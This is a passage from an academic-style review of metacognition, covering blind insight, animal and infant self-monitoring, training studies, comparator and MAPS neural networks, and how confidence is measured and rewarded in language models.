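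The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can fit most results unless an experiment measures or manipulates the decision and confidence samples separately. It behaves like a hierarchical model when the two samples are highly correlated and the confidence sample is noisier, and like a dual-channel model when the correlation is low.

### Blind insight

Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, looked for people who answered at chance but could still tell when they were right. They pooled data from 450 students in eight artificial grammar experiments at their laboratory. Each student memorised strings from one of two grammars, then judged 60 or 64 new strings, half from each grammar, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 50 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain). The researchers compared judgements rated 50 with all the others.

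Scott and colleagues selected low-scoring students on their early trials and analysed their later ones, because some of the low scores would have been due to bad luck. They first split the trials in half, but the 53 students who had scored at or below chance in the first half did better than chance in the second, with a *d*′ of 0.20. They then selected on the first three-quarters of the trials. This left 33 students, whose *d*′ in the last quarter was −0.06, not significantly different from zero.

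The 33 students' type 2 sensitivity in that quarter was 0.23, significantly above zero (*p* = 0.028) and about the same as that of the 165 students who had scored above chance in the selection trials. The 33 were right on 50% of the judgements they made with some confidence but on only 42% of their guesses, so their insight consisted of losing confidence when they were wrong. Scott and colleagues suggest that the students unconsciously monitored their errors using information that was unavailable for the original judgement.

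The students are unlikely to have guessed below chance because they sometimes pressed the wrong key, noticed, and then reported no confidence. This could push guesses 8 points below chance only if the knowledge behind them put confident judgements at least 8 points above chance, but confident judgements were at 50%. Extra thinking time is also an unlikely explanation, because the students could take as long as they liked over the first judgement. In an earlier grammar experiment by Tunney and Shanks, confidence ratings given after the judgement were no more informative than ratings given with it.

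Under signal detection theory, such a result could be an artifact in two ways. First, the signals from grammatical strings could vary more than those from ungrammatical ones, which can inflate type 2 sensitivity. Scott and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times with a difference in variance at the upper end of what their data allowed, and about 1% of runs produced a type 2 sensitivity as high as the one they had observed. Second, the students' criterion could have shifted from trial to trial, hiding a real ability to classify the strings. In simulations with large shifts and a true *d*′ of 0.46, the measured *d*′ fell to zero or below in only 0.2% of runs.

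The result is still less secure than these simulations suggest. Each student's last quarter contained only 15 or 16 trials. The analysis also excluded more than half of the 450 students, apparently because the formulas fail when a student has no trials of some kind, such as confident errors. The 33 students may also have had a little knowledge of the grammar, since the 95% interval for their type 1 *d*′ runs from −0.29 to 0.18. Type 2 sensitivity in these tasks is typically about half of type 1, so if their true *d*′ were 0.18, their expected type 2 sensitivity would be about 0.09. That is within the interval around the observed 0.23, which runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.43.

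However, the students' accuracy was, if anything, slightly below chance, which makes the result harder to explain with a single-channel model. In such a model, a student who follows a mistaken rule should be wrong most often when her signal is strong, and therefore when she is confident, but these students were wrong most often when they were guessing.

Garric and colleagues describe a related pattern in vision, which they call "blindsense". The review *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* summarises their study of 17 patients with damage to one side of the visual cortex. Four of them gave higher ratings on a scale of sensations when a stimulus was present, although they identified it no better than chance. Three of the four were also at chance at detecting whether there was a stimulus. The ratings concerned the stimulus rather than the patients' own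 answers, so they show a separate source of subjective information but not necessarily self-monitoring.

In the two-sample model, blind insight requires a very noisy decision sample and an informative confidence sample. Fleming and Daw write that it can occur as the noise in the decision sample approaches zero, but this appears to be a mistake, because the answers would then almost always be right. If the decision sample were pure noise and the confidence sample had *σᵥ* = 1, the person would answer at chance but could correctly classify 84% of her answers as right or wrong.

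### Insight before competence in the networks

Timmermans and colleagues cited blind insight in 2012 as a reason to separate confidence from the decision. Their signal detection analysis of the comparator found a similar pattern in the blindsight simulation. Type 2 sensitivity peaked early in training, when the first-order network was only beginning to tell stimuli from noise. In the grammar simulation, type 1 and type 2 sensitivity rose together, as a hierarchical model would predict. This contrast is their main evidence that the model is a hybrid.

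The subtraction may explain the early peak. An untrained network gives much the same output whatever the input, for example 0.1 at every position. If a stimulus produces an input of 0.8 at position 2, the difference there is 0.7, while an empty screen gives differences of about −0.1 everywhere. The differences therefore contain an almost complete copy of the input, though they don't yet show which stimuli the network reproduces well.

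Suppose that at this stage the first-order network reports no stimulus on every trial, so it is wrong whenever a stimulus is present and right otherwise. The betting units can learn to bet low when they receive signs of a stimulus and high when they don't, which gives excellent type 2 sensitivity with a type 1 sensitivity of zero. They would be doing the detection task that the first-order network can't yet do. An independent channel can therefore produce good bets without representing anything about how the first-order network reached its answer.

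Scott and colleagues note that the networks' insight was only temporary during training, whereas they think the pattern in their students is stable. They would prefer a model in which expectations from higher levels also change the evidence at lower levels. The comparator has no connections that would allow this.

### Learning how reliable one is

A second source of information is not enough for good confidence judgements. In the two-sample model, the person also needs to know how noisy each sample is and how closely the two are related. Fleming and Daw show in simulations that wrong beliefs about these quantities can make a person overconfident or underconfident. They leave open how people learn these quantities.

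Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, point out that in most models of confidence, the brain reads its current uncertainty directly. They propose that it combines this reading with learned expectations about how noisy its own signals usually are, so that even confidence in a single glance depends partly on past learning. For example, a person might expect her peripheral vision to be less reliable than her central vision before she looks at anything. In experiments by Winter and Peters, errors in such expectations could explain why confidence and accuracy diverged in different parts of the visual field.

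## Self-monitoring without feedback in animals, infants and adults

It is hard to test in adults whether people have to learn how reliable they are, because adults have already had decades of feedback. Researchers know more about what an infant or a laboratory monkey has had the chance to learn, but neither can describe its confidence. Experimenters have to infer it from bets, refusals and requests for help, and rewards can shape all of these.

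### Ruling out a rewarded habit

Suppose a monkey has to classify boxes of dots as dense or sparse, and can press a third icon to skip a trial. Boxes of medium density are the hardest, and the monkey learns to skip them. It may skip them because it feels unsure, or only because it has learned that answering when it sees a medium box often leads to a penalty. The second explanation doesn't require the monkey to know anything about itself.

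In a transfer test, the monkey gets a new task with different stimuli and no retraining, so it can't use what it learned about dots to decide which trials to skip. In a withheld-feedback test, the experimenter hides or delays the results, which makes it harder for the monkey to learn which stimuli lead to errors.

Testing without feedback on a familiar task would not distinguish the comparator from the hidden-unit reader, since both can bet without feedback once trained. Successful transfer to a new task, which the comparator showed in the grammar simulation, is evidence against a reader trained on one task, but not against a reader trained on many.

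The strictest test would combine the two, by giving the animal a new task and recording its judgements before any results arrive.

### Bets that carry over to a new task

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, tested rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. When the monkeys moved to a new perceptual task and then to a memory task, their bets immediately tracked their accuracy.

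*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, describes the memory task. A monkey saw six pictures, then had to find the one that reappeared in a set of nine. After answering, it touched a high- or low-confidence icon. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward only if the answer was right, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small one. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after errors.

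This payoff rule makes a low bet more attractive than it was for GY or the grammar volunteers. Suppose a high bet wins or loses three tokens and a low bet always earns one. A monkey that is right with probability *p* should then bet high only if 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is more than 1, or *p* is above two thirds. So a monkey may bet low even when it thinks it is doing better than guessing.

Links between particular stimuli and bets can't explain this transfer, because the length of a line doesn't indicate whether a picture is familiar. But the monkeys could have transferred a cue such as response time. If slow answers had often been wrong in the perceptual tasks, a monkey could have learned to bet low after any slow answer, and the same rule would work in the memory task. Such a monkey would resemble a reader trained on several tasks.

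Morgan, Kornell and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Their two macaques, which had also been trained to bet after answering, transferred that skill to a new memory task. Both then managed to bet before answering. The speed of an answer can't guide a bet made before it, so the monkeys must have had some other sign of whether they would remember.

However, Morgan and colleagues tested only two animals, and monkeys can also transfer rules that have nothing to do with self-monitoring. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes a rule that requires choosing a smaller amount of food to receive a larger one. Rhesus monkeys can apply it to new amounts, and even to the quality of food instead of its quantity. Still, transfer often fails. For example, great apes that had learned to get food past one kind of trap could not apply the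 lesson to another trap that worked the same way.

These results favour a general signal of accuracy over the single-task reader. They don't show that the signal is built in, because the monkeys had learned to bet through long training with rewards. The new tasks also rewarded their bets, so only the first trials were free of new training. In a second experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. This is evidence that monkeys can act on a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't favour either mechanism, because the monkeys had to learn when to ask.

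### Delayed feedback and the associative explanation

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues gave people and two monkeys a density-judgment task in which they could decline trials. Participants completed four trials before receiving the results of all four together. The people and one monkey still declined in a way that didn't depend on the feedback.

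Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, combined this method with transfer. They gave people and monkeys a series of qualitatively different tasks and changed the order of the delayed results, so that neither group could match a reward or penalty to a trial by its position in the sequence. The monkeys still avoided the hardest trials.

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, responded that simple reinforcement learning could explain such behaviour. Even when the animal doesn't know which response earned which result, it can learn from block totals. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −2 and a skipped trial 0. The monkey is right half the time on one hard stimulus, so answering it is worth −0.5 on average. If the other three trials in the block are worth 0.4 each on average, the block total will average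 0.7 when the monkey answers the hard stimulus and 1.2 when it skips it.

A learner that credits every response in the block with the whole total would therefore come to prefer skipping, although it never finds out the result of any single trial. The other three trials add noise, so it might need about four times as much experience as with immediate feedback. Rearranging the results makes no difference, because the total stays the same. Delaying feedback therefore slows this kind of learning but doesn't rule it out. We could rule it out only if the monkeys chose well in the first few blocks of each new task, before they could learn much from the totals.

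Jozefowiez, in *Metacognition in animals*, also describes a model that uses only familiar learning principles. Researchers had commonly looked for two signs of metacognition. Animals should decline tests more often as trials get harder, and they should be more accurate when they choose to take a test than when they have no choice. The model produces both signs in most of the tasks it addresses.

A monkey can skip harder trials more often, and be more accurate on the trials it takes, by sorting what it sees into three categories. Suppose stimuli that call for "dense" produce a signal with an average of 1 and those that call for "sparse" produce one with an average of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monkey that answers according to the sign of the signal will be right 84% of the time. If it treats signals between −0.5 and 0.5 as a third category, "medium", and skips those trials,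 it will be right on 91% of the trials it takes. It will also skip harder stimuli more often, because their averages are closer to zero and more of their signals fall in the middle range.

J. David Smith and others who defend animal metacognition reply that associative models don't explain why species differ. Capuchin monkeys, for example, learned to classify "intermediate" densities well but rarely used an "uncertain" response to decline a trial, even when errors brought penalties. If declining were just another way of classifying the stimulus, capuchins should have found it as easy as the intermediate response. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, see this as evidence against that explanation of macaque behavior. But the capuchins earned a reward for correct "intermediate" responses and none for "uncertain" ones. They also tolerate risk well, and when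 experimenters changed the rewards, they declined more often on trials where they were likely to fail. The species difference could therefore partly reflect how willing each species is to take risks.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the primate results. The disagreement is partly about what counts as associative. On a broad definition, learning is associative if the result of a response makes an animal more or less likely to respond that way again in the same state. That state could be internal, such as a conflict between two possible answers. An animal that learned to skip whenever it was in conflict would be both learning by association and monitoring itself.

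Both the reader and the comparator's betting units learn in this way, each from a different internal signal. So if the associative explanation covers internal states, it is compatible with both networks. If it covers only links with external stimuli, evidence against it supports some kind of self-monitoring but doesn't favour either network.

### Objections to wagering

Fleming and Dolan (2012) point out in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that when an animal declines a trial, it gives no answer, so nobody can check whether it would have been right. Bets placed after an answer avoid this basic limitation because every trial has both an answer and a bet.

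In 2016, Andrea Insabato, Mario Pannunzi and Gustavo Deco argued that even wagering tasks may not require metacognition, because an ordinary decision process could produce the same behaviour. In the density task, the monkey could divide the signal into four ranges and learn one response for each: "sparse" with a high bet below −1, "sparse" with a low bet from −1 to 0, "dense" with a low bet from 0 to 1, and "dense" with a high bet above 1. With the same signals as before, it would bet high on 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Its bets would help predict whether its answers were right, although it had only learned to sort stimuli into four categories.

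This is the single-channel model described differently. If it shows that monkeys lack metacognition, it raises the same doubt about many human confidence ratings, because the model also explains those fairly well. It seems more reasonable to conclude that some wagering tasks require very little metarepresentation, whoever performs them.

Some results require more than a single signal. Subias and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which changing the contrast of the pictures changed monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. In other experiments, temporarily deactivating parts of the frontal cortex impaired monkeys' confidence judgements about their memories without impairing the memories themselves. If the answer and the bet came directly from one signal, the bets should have remained as informative as before. These results fit both networks, since neither needs its second-order network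 to answer, but they also fit a hierarchical model.

In one of these studies, monkeys used their response times as a cue only after the experimenters disrupted their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. This suggests that the monkeys normally had a better source of confidence and relied on response speed when they lost it.

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports an experiment in which four macaques showed their confidence by how much time they would bet on an answer. The researchers measured metacognitive efficiency, or meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′, on 20 days for a perceptual task and a memory task. All four monkeys scored above zero on both tasks. Their efficiency remained steady over the 20 days, so continued practice with rewards apparently didn't improve it. That could be because the signal was built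 in, or because training had already taught the monkeys all they would learn.

Even if macaques have a general signal, their monitoring may depend partly on the task. In another experiment described by Subias and colleagues, monkeys judged their performance more consistently within memory tasks or within perception tasks than across the two. A comparator that made the same comparison in every task would not obviously produce this difference, but separate comparators for memory and perception could.

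### Foreseeing success

Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, asked whether macaques can predict how well they will do. Four macaques chose between two displays of moving dots, then had to report which way the dots in the chosen display were moving. In one display, the share of dots moving together ranged from 3% to 75%, so the task could be very hard, but a right answer always earned juice. In the other, all the dots moved together, so the task was easy, but a right answer earned juice with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which the number of dots indicated.

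To choose well, a monkey had to compare its own chance of success on the harder task with the chance of a payout on the easier one. After the choice, the display rotated by 90 degrees, so the monkey couldn't work out its answer in advance. Over 48 sessions, all four monkeys chose the harder task more often when it was the better option. One monkey made little use of its own chance of success overall, but all four used it when the harder task was not too difficult. The 23 people who did the same task used their own chance of success across the whole range of difficulty.

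The monkeys received juice for right answers throughout training and testing, so they could have learned how often each level of movement led to success. They would then have known the value of the displays, as a player in the Iowa Gambling Task learns the value of the decks. But Miyamoto and colleagues report that after choosing the harder task, the monkeys performed better if they had given up a good alternative than if they had given up a poor one. This suggests that they also noticed how well they were likely to do on that particular trial. The comparison is informative only when the movement is equally clear in both cases, since a monkey will also give up a good alternative when the dots are easy to see. The experiment extends the evidence for self-monitoring to future performance, but it does not show whether the ability needs feedback.

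### Looking before choosing

Some experiments require no training. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys made a single decision after watching a person appear to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw where the food went tended to search there. Monkeys whose view was blocked tended to look first into a central spot from which they could check both possible hiding places.

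*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* found that wild monkeys seek information much as captive ones do, and concluded that extensive training can't be the cause of this behavior. Some of the wild monkeys also took into account how hard it was to look or how good the food was.

This is good evidence that some adaptive responses to ignorance don't require laboratory rewards. But the monkeys had spent their lives looking for food and finding out whether they had looked in the right place. They also didn't evaluate an answer of their own, as a comparator does. A monkey that remembers no location may look around simply because no particular choice attracts it. Subias and colleagues call this response competition and think it could still explain most experiments with tubes. The results are evidence against the idea that macaques need a formal secondary task, but they don't support one network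 over the other.

### Infants and children

Young children do poorly when experimenters ask them about their own knowledge. As Proust (2019) explains, many developmental psychologists concluded from this that children can't assess their uncertainty until they can read their own minds, at around age five. Experiments with animals prompted researchers to look for signs of this ability that don't depend on language.

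In 2016, Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider reported signs of self-monitoring in infants of 12 and 18 months. The 18-month-olds persisted longer in their initial choice when it was right than when it was wrong. The 12-month-olds showed an error-related negativity, an electrical brain signal that follows mistakes in adults.

Infants can be tested on persistence without being trained to bet, because they already search for things they want. But a stronger memory of where a toy is would make an infant both more likely to choose correctly and more willing to keep searching. A single memory signal could therefore link persistence to accuracy without the infant separately assessing whether it chose correctly.

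The error signal is closer to what a comparator would produce. In adults, it appears within about a tenth of a second of a mistaken response, before any external feedback. The brain may be comparing the response it made with the one it should have made. On another influential theory, the signal depends on predictions learned from rewards. A 12-month-old infant has also had a year of feedback from actions that worked or failed. The finding suggests that error detection doesn't need language or a formal secondary task, but it can't show that the comparison is innate.

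Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Kouider also tested whether 20-month-olds would ask for help. The infants pointed to where they thought a toy was hidden. One group could turn to a caregiver when they had forgotten, and the other had to decide alone. The infants who could ask for help did so selectively, especially when the choice was hard, and made fewer errors as a result.

In this experiment, the infants who could ask for help had a familiarization phase that introduced the option, so they had a chance to learn what asking would achieve. But they didn't need hundreds of rewarded bets to learn when to ask, as a hidden-unit reader starting from random connections would. This favours an internal signal that exists before the task, as in the comparator, or one that the infant has learned to use with other people at home.

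In a study modelled on an earlier one with chimpanzees, children aged three to five answered a memory question. Before receiving any feedback, they had to decide whether to walk to another place, where they would find a reward if their answer was right. Both the children and the chimpanzees made the trip more often after right answers, and they needed little training. But they found out the result afterwards, so over many trials they could have learned to walk when a memory felt strong.

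The ability to revise a judgement may take longer to develop. In an experiment described by Subias and colleagues, children and chimpanzees chose the larger of two rewards in boxes. The experimenters then rotated the boxes so that magnifying or shrinking lenses seemed to reverse the sizes. Five-year-olds and chimpanzees looked again from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. When another person's choice contradicted theirs, children of every age tested looked again. The three-year-olds could therefore respond to disagreement but may not have noticed a conflict between two of their own impressions.

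*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* distinguishes between an animal wavering between two answers and using its own wavering as a reason to seek information. Research on children and education suggests that people often have to learn to use such signs. So the signal could arise automatically while its use has to be learned, as with the comparator.

### Training adults to judge themselves

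Adults seem to bring some general monitoring ability to a new task. Fleming and Dolan describe an experiment in which people judged the orientation of some stimuli and the contrast of others. People who performed well on one task did not necessarily perform well on the other, but those with good type 2 sensitivity on one usually had it on the other too. This is easier to explain with a comparator, or with a reader that has learned from many tasks, than with a separate reader for each task.

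If feedback teaches self-monitoring, more feedback might improve it. In 2019, Jason Carpenter and colleagues gave people eight sessions of training on a perceptual task. One group of 29 received feedback on their confidence judgements, and a control group of 32 received feedback only on their answers. Confidence became better calibrated in the first group than in the second. The improvement also transferred to untrained stimuli and to a memory task.

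Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better type 2 sensitivity. Carpenter's group measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and always says she is 90% sure. Her score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25.

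If she learns to say 70% every time, her score improves to 0.21, although she still can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Carpenter's group therefore also measured metacognitive efficiency, and found that both efficiency and overall confidence had changed.

Martin Rouy and colleagues tried to replicate this result in 2022 after identifying two possible problems with the original experiment. It had not rewarded people in the initial session, and its instructions about the confidence scale did not match the reward rule. Either problem could have made people's judgements seem to improve without any gain in self-monitoring. After correcting both, Rouy's group found moderate evidence that training did not improve metacognitive performance.

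Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev reached a similar conclusion the same year with a much larger sample. In two experiments with 518 people, about half received feedback after every trial of a perceptual task and the rest received none. Feedback had no effect on type 1 or type 2 sensitivity, even after seven days of training, but it reduced people's bias towards one answer and brought their overall confidence closer to their accuracy.

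Haddara and Rahnev's study bears most directly of the three on the choice between the two networks. A hidden-unit reader that starts afresh on each task should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as feedback accumulates, but the participants did not improve at this. They used the feedback to set their threshold, as a comparator's betting units could do without changing the comparison itself. However, a reader that had finished learning long ago would produce the same result, and Pasquali and colleagues themselves expected any further adjustments in adults to be tiny. The evidence is therefore against new learning of the signal in adulthood, but it doesn't show how people acquired that signal as children.

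### Judging one's own confidence

If people learn self-monitoring through tasks that reward it, they should have trouble with self-judgements that almost nobody has practised. In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition* (2022), Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues asked 12 experienced observers, including three of the study's authors, to judge their confidence in their own confidence.

On each trial, an observer saw two striped patches and chose the one with wider stripes, then reported high or low confidence in the answer. After two such trials, she chose which of her confidence ratings had better reflected her performance, then reported high or low confidence in that choice. Each observer completed 800 trials of the perceptual task, with an average accuracy of 78%.

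The judgements were informative at every level. The observers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the trials they chose than in those they rejected, and this advantage was greater when they were confident in their choice. Adding the final rating significantly improved a statistical model of the results.

When one rating was high and the other low, the observers chose the low one 34% of the time on average, which suggests that they hadn't misunderstood the task and simply chosen the trial on which they felt surer. Choosing the low rating can be correct. Suppose an observer reports high confidence whenever the difference between the patches seems greater than 1. If it seems to be 0.1 on one trial and 1.2 on the next, she reports low confidence and then high confidence. Her low rating is the safer one because 0.1 is further from her threshold than 1.2 is.

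As this example shows, an observer can make all these judgements from one signal by repeatedly asking how far it was from the relevant threshold, so she doesn't need a new network for each level. Recht and colleagues also think it unrealistic that each further level has its own, higher brain area, and suggest that people reuse one general mechanism. They found that a model needed about 50 distinct levels of evidence to do as well as one with a continuous signal, so an internal label of "high" or "low" would not be enough.

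Reusing the mechanism adds noise with each judgement. Even an ideal observer's judgements become less informative at higher levels, and Recht and colleagues estimate that it could take 8,000 trials to detect an ability one level further up. Their preferred model has two kinds of noise, one that carries over to the next level and one that affects only the current response. The evidence for this model is weak, because a version with a single kind of noise scored slightly better on average on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

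A reader that needs separate training for each kind of bet can't easily explain the experiment. A general mechanism explains it better, but that mechanism need not be a comparator, since the observers could base all their judgements on the strength of the original signal. Experienced observers have also had plenty of practice at ordinary confidence ratings, which may have taught them how to use that signal.

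## Trained and untrained confidence in artificial networks

Researchers can say exactly what an artificial network has learned from, but they cannot list all the feedback an adult has had on her own judgement. With networks, they can therefore compare confidence that a network has been trained to express with uncertainty present in the network without such training.

### Betting on a moving average

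The most direct successor to the comparator network is the Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Learning (MAPS). A team including Pasquali and Cleeremans introduced it in a short workshop paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). The team's lead author, Vargas Mazuera (2025), describes it more fully in his Université de Montréal master's thesis, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*.

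MAPS keeps the subtraction and the two betting units. It adds a "cascade", in which activity in the main network builds up over 50 small steps. At each step, a unit keeps 98% of its previous activity and adds 2% of its new input.

Vargas Mazuera also applied the design to simple video games, where the comparator can't check the move because the input doesn't contain the right one. Instead, the network uses its hidden activity to reconstruct what entered the hidden layer, and the comparator subtracts this reconstruction from the original. A large difference means that the hidden layer represents the current screen badly, which may or may not lead to a bad move.

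The betting units also need to learn which bet was right. For this, MAPS uses a moving average of the rewards. After a reward *rₜ*, the average becomes

*Eₜ* = 0.45*rₜ* + 0.55*Eₜ*₋₁,

and the right bet is high if *rₜ* is greater than *Eₜ*. If the average was 2 and the new reward is 3, the average rises to 2.45 and the right bet is high. A reward exceeds the new average exactly when it exceeds the old one, so the right bet depends only on whether the latest reward beat the recent average.

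This secondary task is supervised, although it resembles reinforcement learning because its labels come from the game's rewards. The training procedure converts each reward into target values for the two betting units, 1 and 0 if a high bet was correct or 0 and 1 if a low bet was correct. The bets themselves earn no reward, and the network receives the correct values whichever bet it placed.

The label also reflects the game more than the quality of the network's choices. Suppose each step earns either one point or zero. As long as the average is below 1, only a step that earns a point beats it, so the betting units learn to predict whether the step earned a point. In a game where the player has to hit a ball, a perfect move while the ball is still in the air would call for a low bet, because that step earns no point.

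### Testing the parts of MAPS

Vargas Mazuera trained versions of MAPS with and without each component, using 500 runs per version for the blindsight and grammar tasks. The table gives average accuracy on the main task, followed by the share of advantageous wagers.

| Version | Blindsight | Grammar, short training | Grammar, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 95%, 50% | 54%, 14% | 63%, 38% |
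| Cascade only | 97%, 50% | 61%, 17% | 64%, 39% |
| Second-order network only | 96%, 86% | 57%, 83% | 64%, 59% |
| Both (MAPS) | 97%, 85% | 62%, 82% | 66%, 58% |

Most of the improvement on the main task came from the cascade. Without it, the second-order network significantly improved accuracy only in the grammar task with short training, from 54% to 57%.

The second-order network greatly increased advantageous wagers, but the increase may not reflect self-monitoring. In the blindsight task, the main network answered correctly on about 96% of trials. If a high wager was advantageous whenever the answer was correct, always wagering high would have been advantageous on about 96% of trials, compared with 86% for the trained networks. If not, the advantageous wager must have depended on something other than whether the answer was correct, such as whether a stimulus was present.

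In the grammar task, the versions without a second-order network wagered advantageously on only 14% of trials after short training and 38% after long training. Scores so far below 50% suggest that these versions nearly always made the same bet, usually the wrong one. Reversing all their bets would have given 86% and 62%, slightly better than the scores of the trained second-order networks. The trained second-order networks may therefore have learned little more than which bet was usually right.

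For the games, Vargas Mazuera reports only the rewards, not the quality of the bets. He trained each version three times on each of five games. The last column of the table is for a published "actor-critic" program, in which one part chooses moves and another estimates how good they are.

| Game | Neither component | Cascade only | Second-order network only | MAPS | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
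| Seaquest | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 |

The best result for MAPS is in Seaquest, where neither component helped alone but the two together more than doubled the reward. In Space Invaders, the cascade did better without the second-order network. The actor-critic program earned more than twice as much as MAPS in Space Invaders and about 45% more in Breakout. The thesis still claims that MAPS outperforms the actor-critic program in every game, because its improvement over the basic version has a higher *t*-score, but a *t*-score also depends on how much the runs vary.

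Results from multiplayer games are less consistent. In the workshop paper in the volume by Alon and colleagues, adding a second-order network without the cascade raised the reward in the game Territory Inside Out from 63.5 to 76.5. In the thesis, which used a fifth as many training steps, the same change lowered it slightly, from 57.9 to 54.0. MAPS with both components scored even lower, at 48.5.

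The published equations don't let a bet influence the next move, so even a reliable improvement in the games wouldn't show that MAPS uses its confidence. The bets can affect play only through training, because the betting error also changes the main network's connections. Learning to predict rewards could improve the hidden layer even if nothing used the predictions. A good control would train the betting units to predict another feature of the game, such as an enemy's position. If the rewards improved just as much, the benefit would have little to do with confidence.

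Training the main network on betting errors also makes the second-order network less independent than the original comparator. The main network would learn to play differently if the second-order network were removed before training, even though removing it after training would not change any moves.

### Uncertainty without a secondary task

A network can also represent uncertainty without being trained to report it. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained simple networks on nine perceptual tasks and gave them only the correct answer after each trial. In the categorization tasks, the output units came to approximate the probability of each category. The average error is smallest when an output matches the true probability, as with the hidden-unit reader's high-bet unit. When a well-trained network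 chooses the most probable category, the output for that category also estimates how likely the network is to be right.

Tasks with a continuous answer, such as an object's position, are more interesting because the network outputs a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. Orhan and Ma trained a network to estimate a position from two noisy cues. They then froze its hidden layer and connected it to a new network that also received a third cue.

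To use the third cue well, the new network had to know how reliable the estimate from the first two cues was. Suppose the first two cues suggest a position of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the third suggests 16 with a standard deviation of 2. If each estimate gets a weight of one over its squared standard deviation, the best combined answer is

(10 × 1 + 16 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 11.2.

If the first two cues had a standard deviation of 4 instead, they would still indicate a position of 10, but the best answer would be 14.8. The new network performed nearly as well as possible, so the frozen hidden layer must have carried information about reliability as well as position.

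This information also helped with unfamiliar combinations of cues. In one test, Orhan and Ma trained a network on only 50 examples, in which the cues were either both weak or both strong. The network then gave sensible weights to cues that differed in strength by up to a factor of five. Its typical error was about 11% larger than the smallest possible error.

These networks needed no secondary task to represent uncertainty, but the new network still had to learn to use that uncertainty. The uncertainty was also about the stimulus rather than the network, so damage to the output connections wouldn't change it.

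In *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, by contrast, Zhang, Cheng and Yang (2020) trained a network on a task where it could act on its uncertainty. The network had 128 hidden units and learned to predict the next event in sequences of stimuli, actions and rewards. In that task, it had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. On half of the trials, it could instead choose a "sure target" that gave a smaller but certain reward.

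The network chose the sure target more often when the movement was weak or brief. Its answers were more accurate when it declined the sure target than when the sure target was not offered. Monkeys had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment. About 89 of the hidden units responded differently depending on which direction the network would choose. When it chose the sure target, their activity was between the levels for the two directions.

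A single signal is therefore enough to explain this behaviour, with intermediate activity leading the network to choose the sure target. Training on the task taught the network when to decline, but it didn't need a separate second-order network.

### Three sources of confidence in a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The simplest measure of its confidence is the average probability of the tokens in its answer. This measure requires no training in self-assessment.

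Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues prompted models to judge their answers "true" or "false" and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. Others ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

A third approach is to train the model to give good confidence estimates. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target.

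In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared answer probabilities, prompted confidence and trained confidence in versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model is small for a language model, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), so larger models may behave differently.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Companies often train language models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This teaches the model to guess, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets no less reward than saying "I don't know".

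Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They then subtracted the squared gap between this confidence and the result:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. With a confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns only 0.19, but a wrong one costs only 0.01.

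If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*. At that point, it equals

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This increases with *p*, so the model does best by outputting the answer most likely to be right, with a confidence equal to the true probability that the answer is right.

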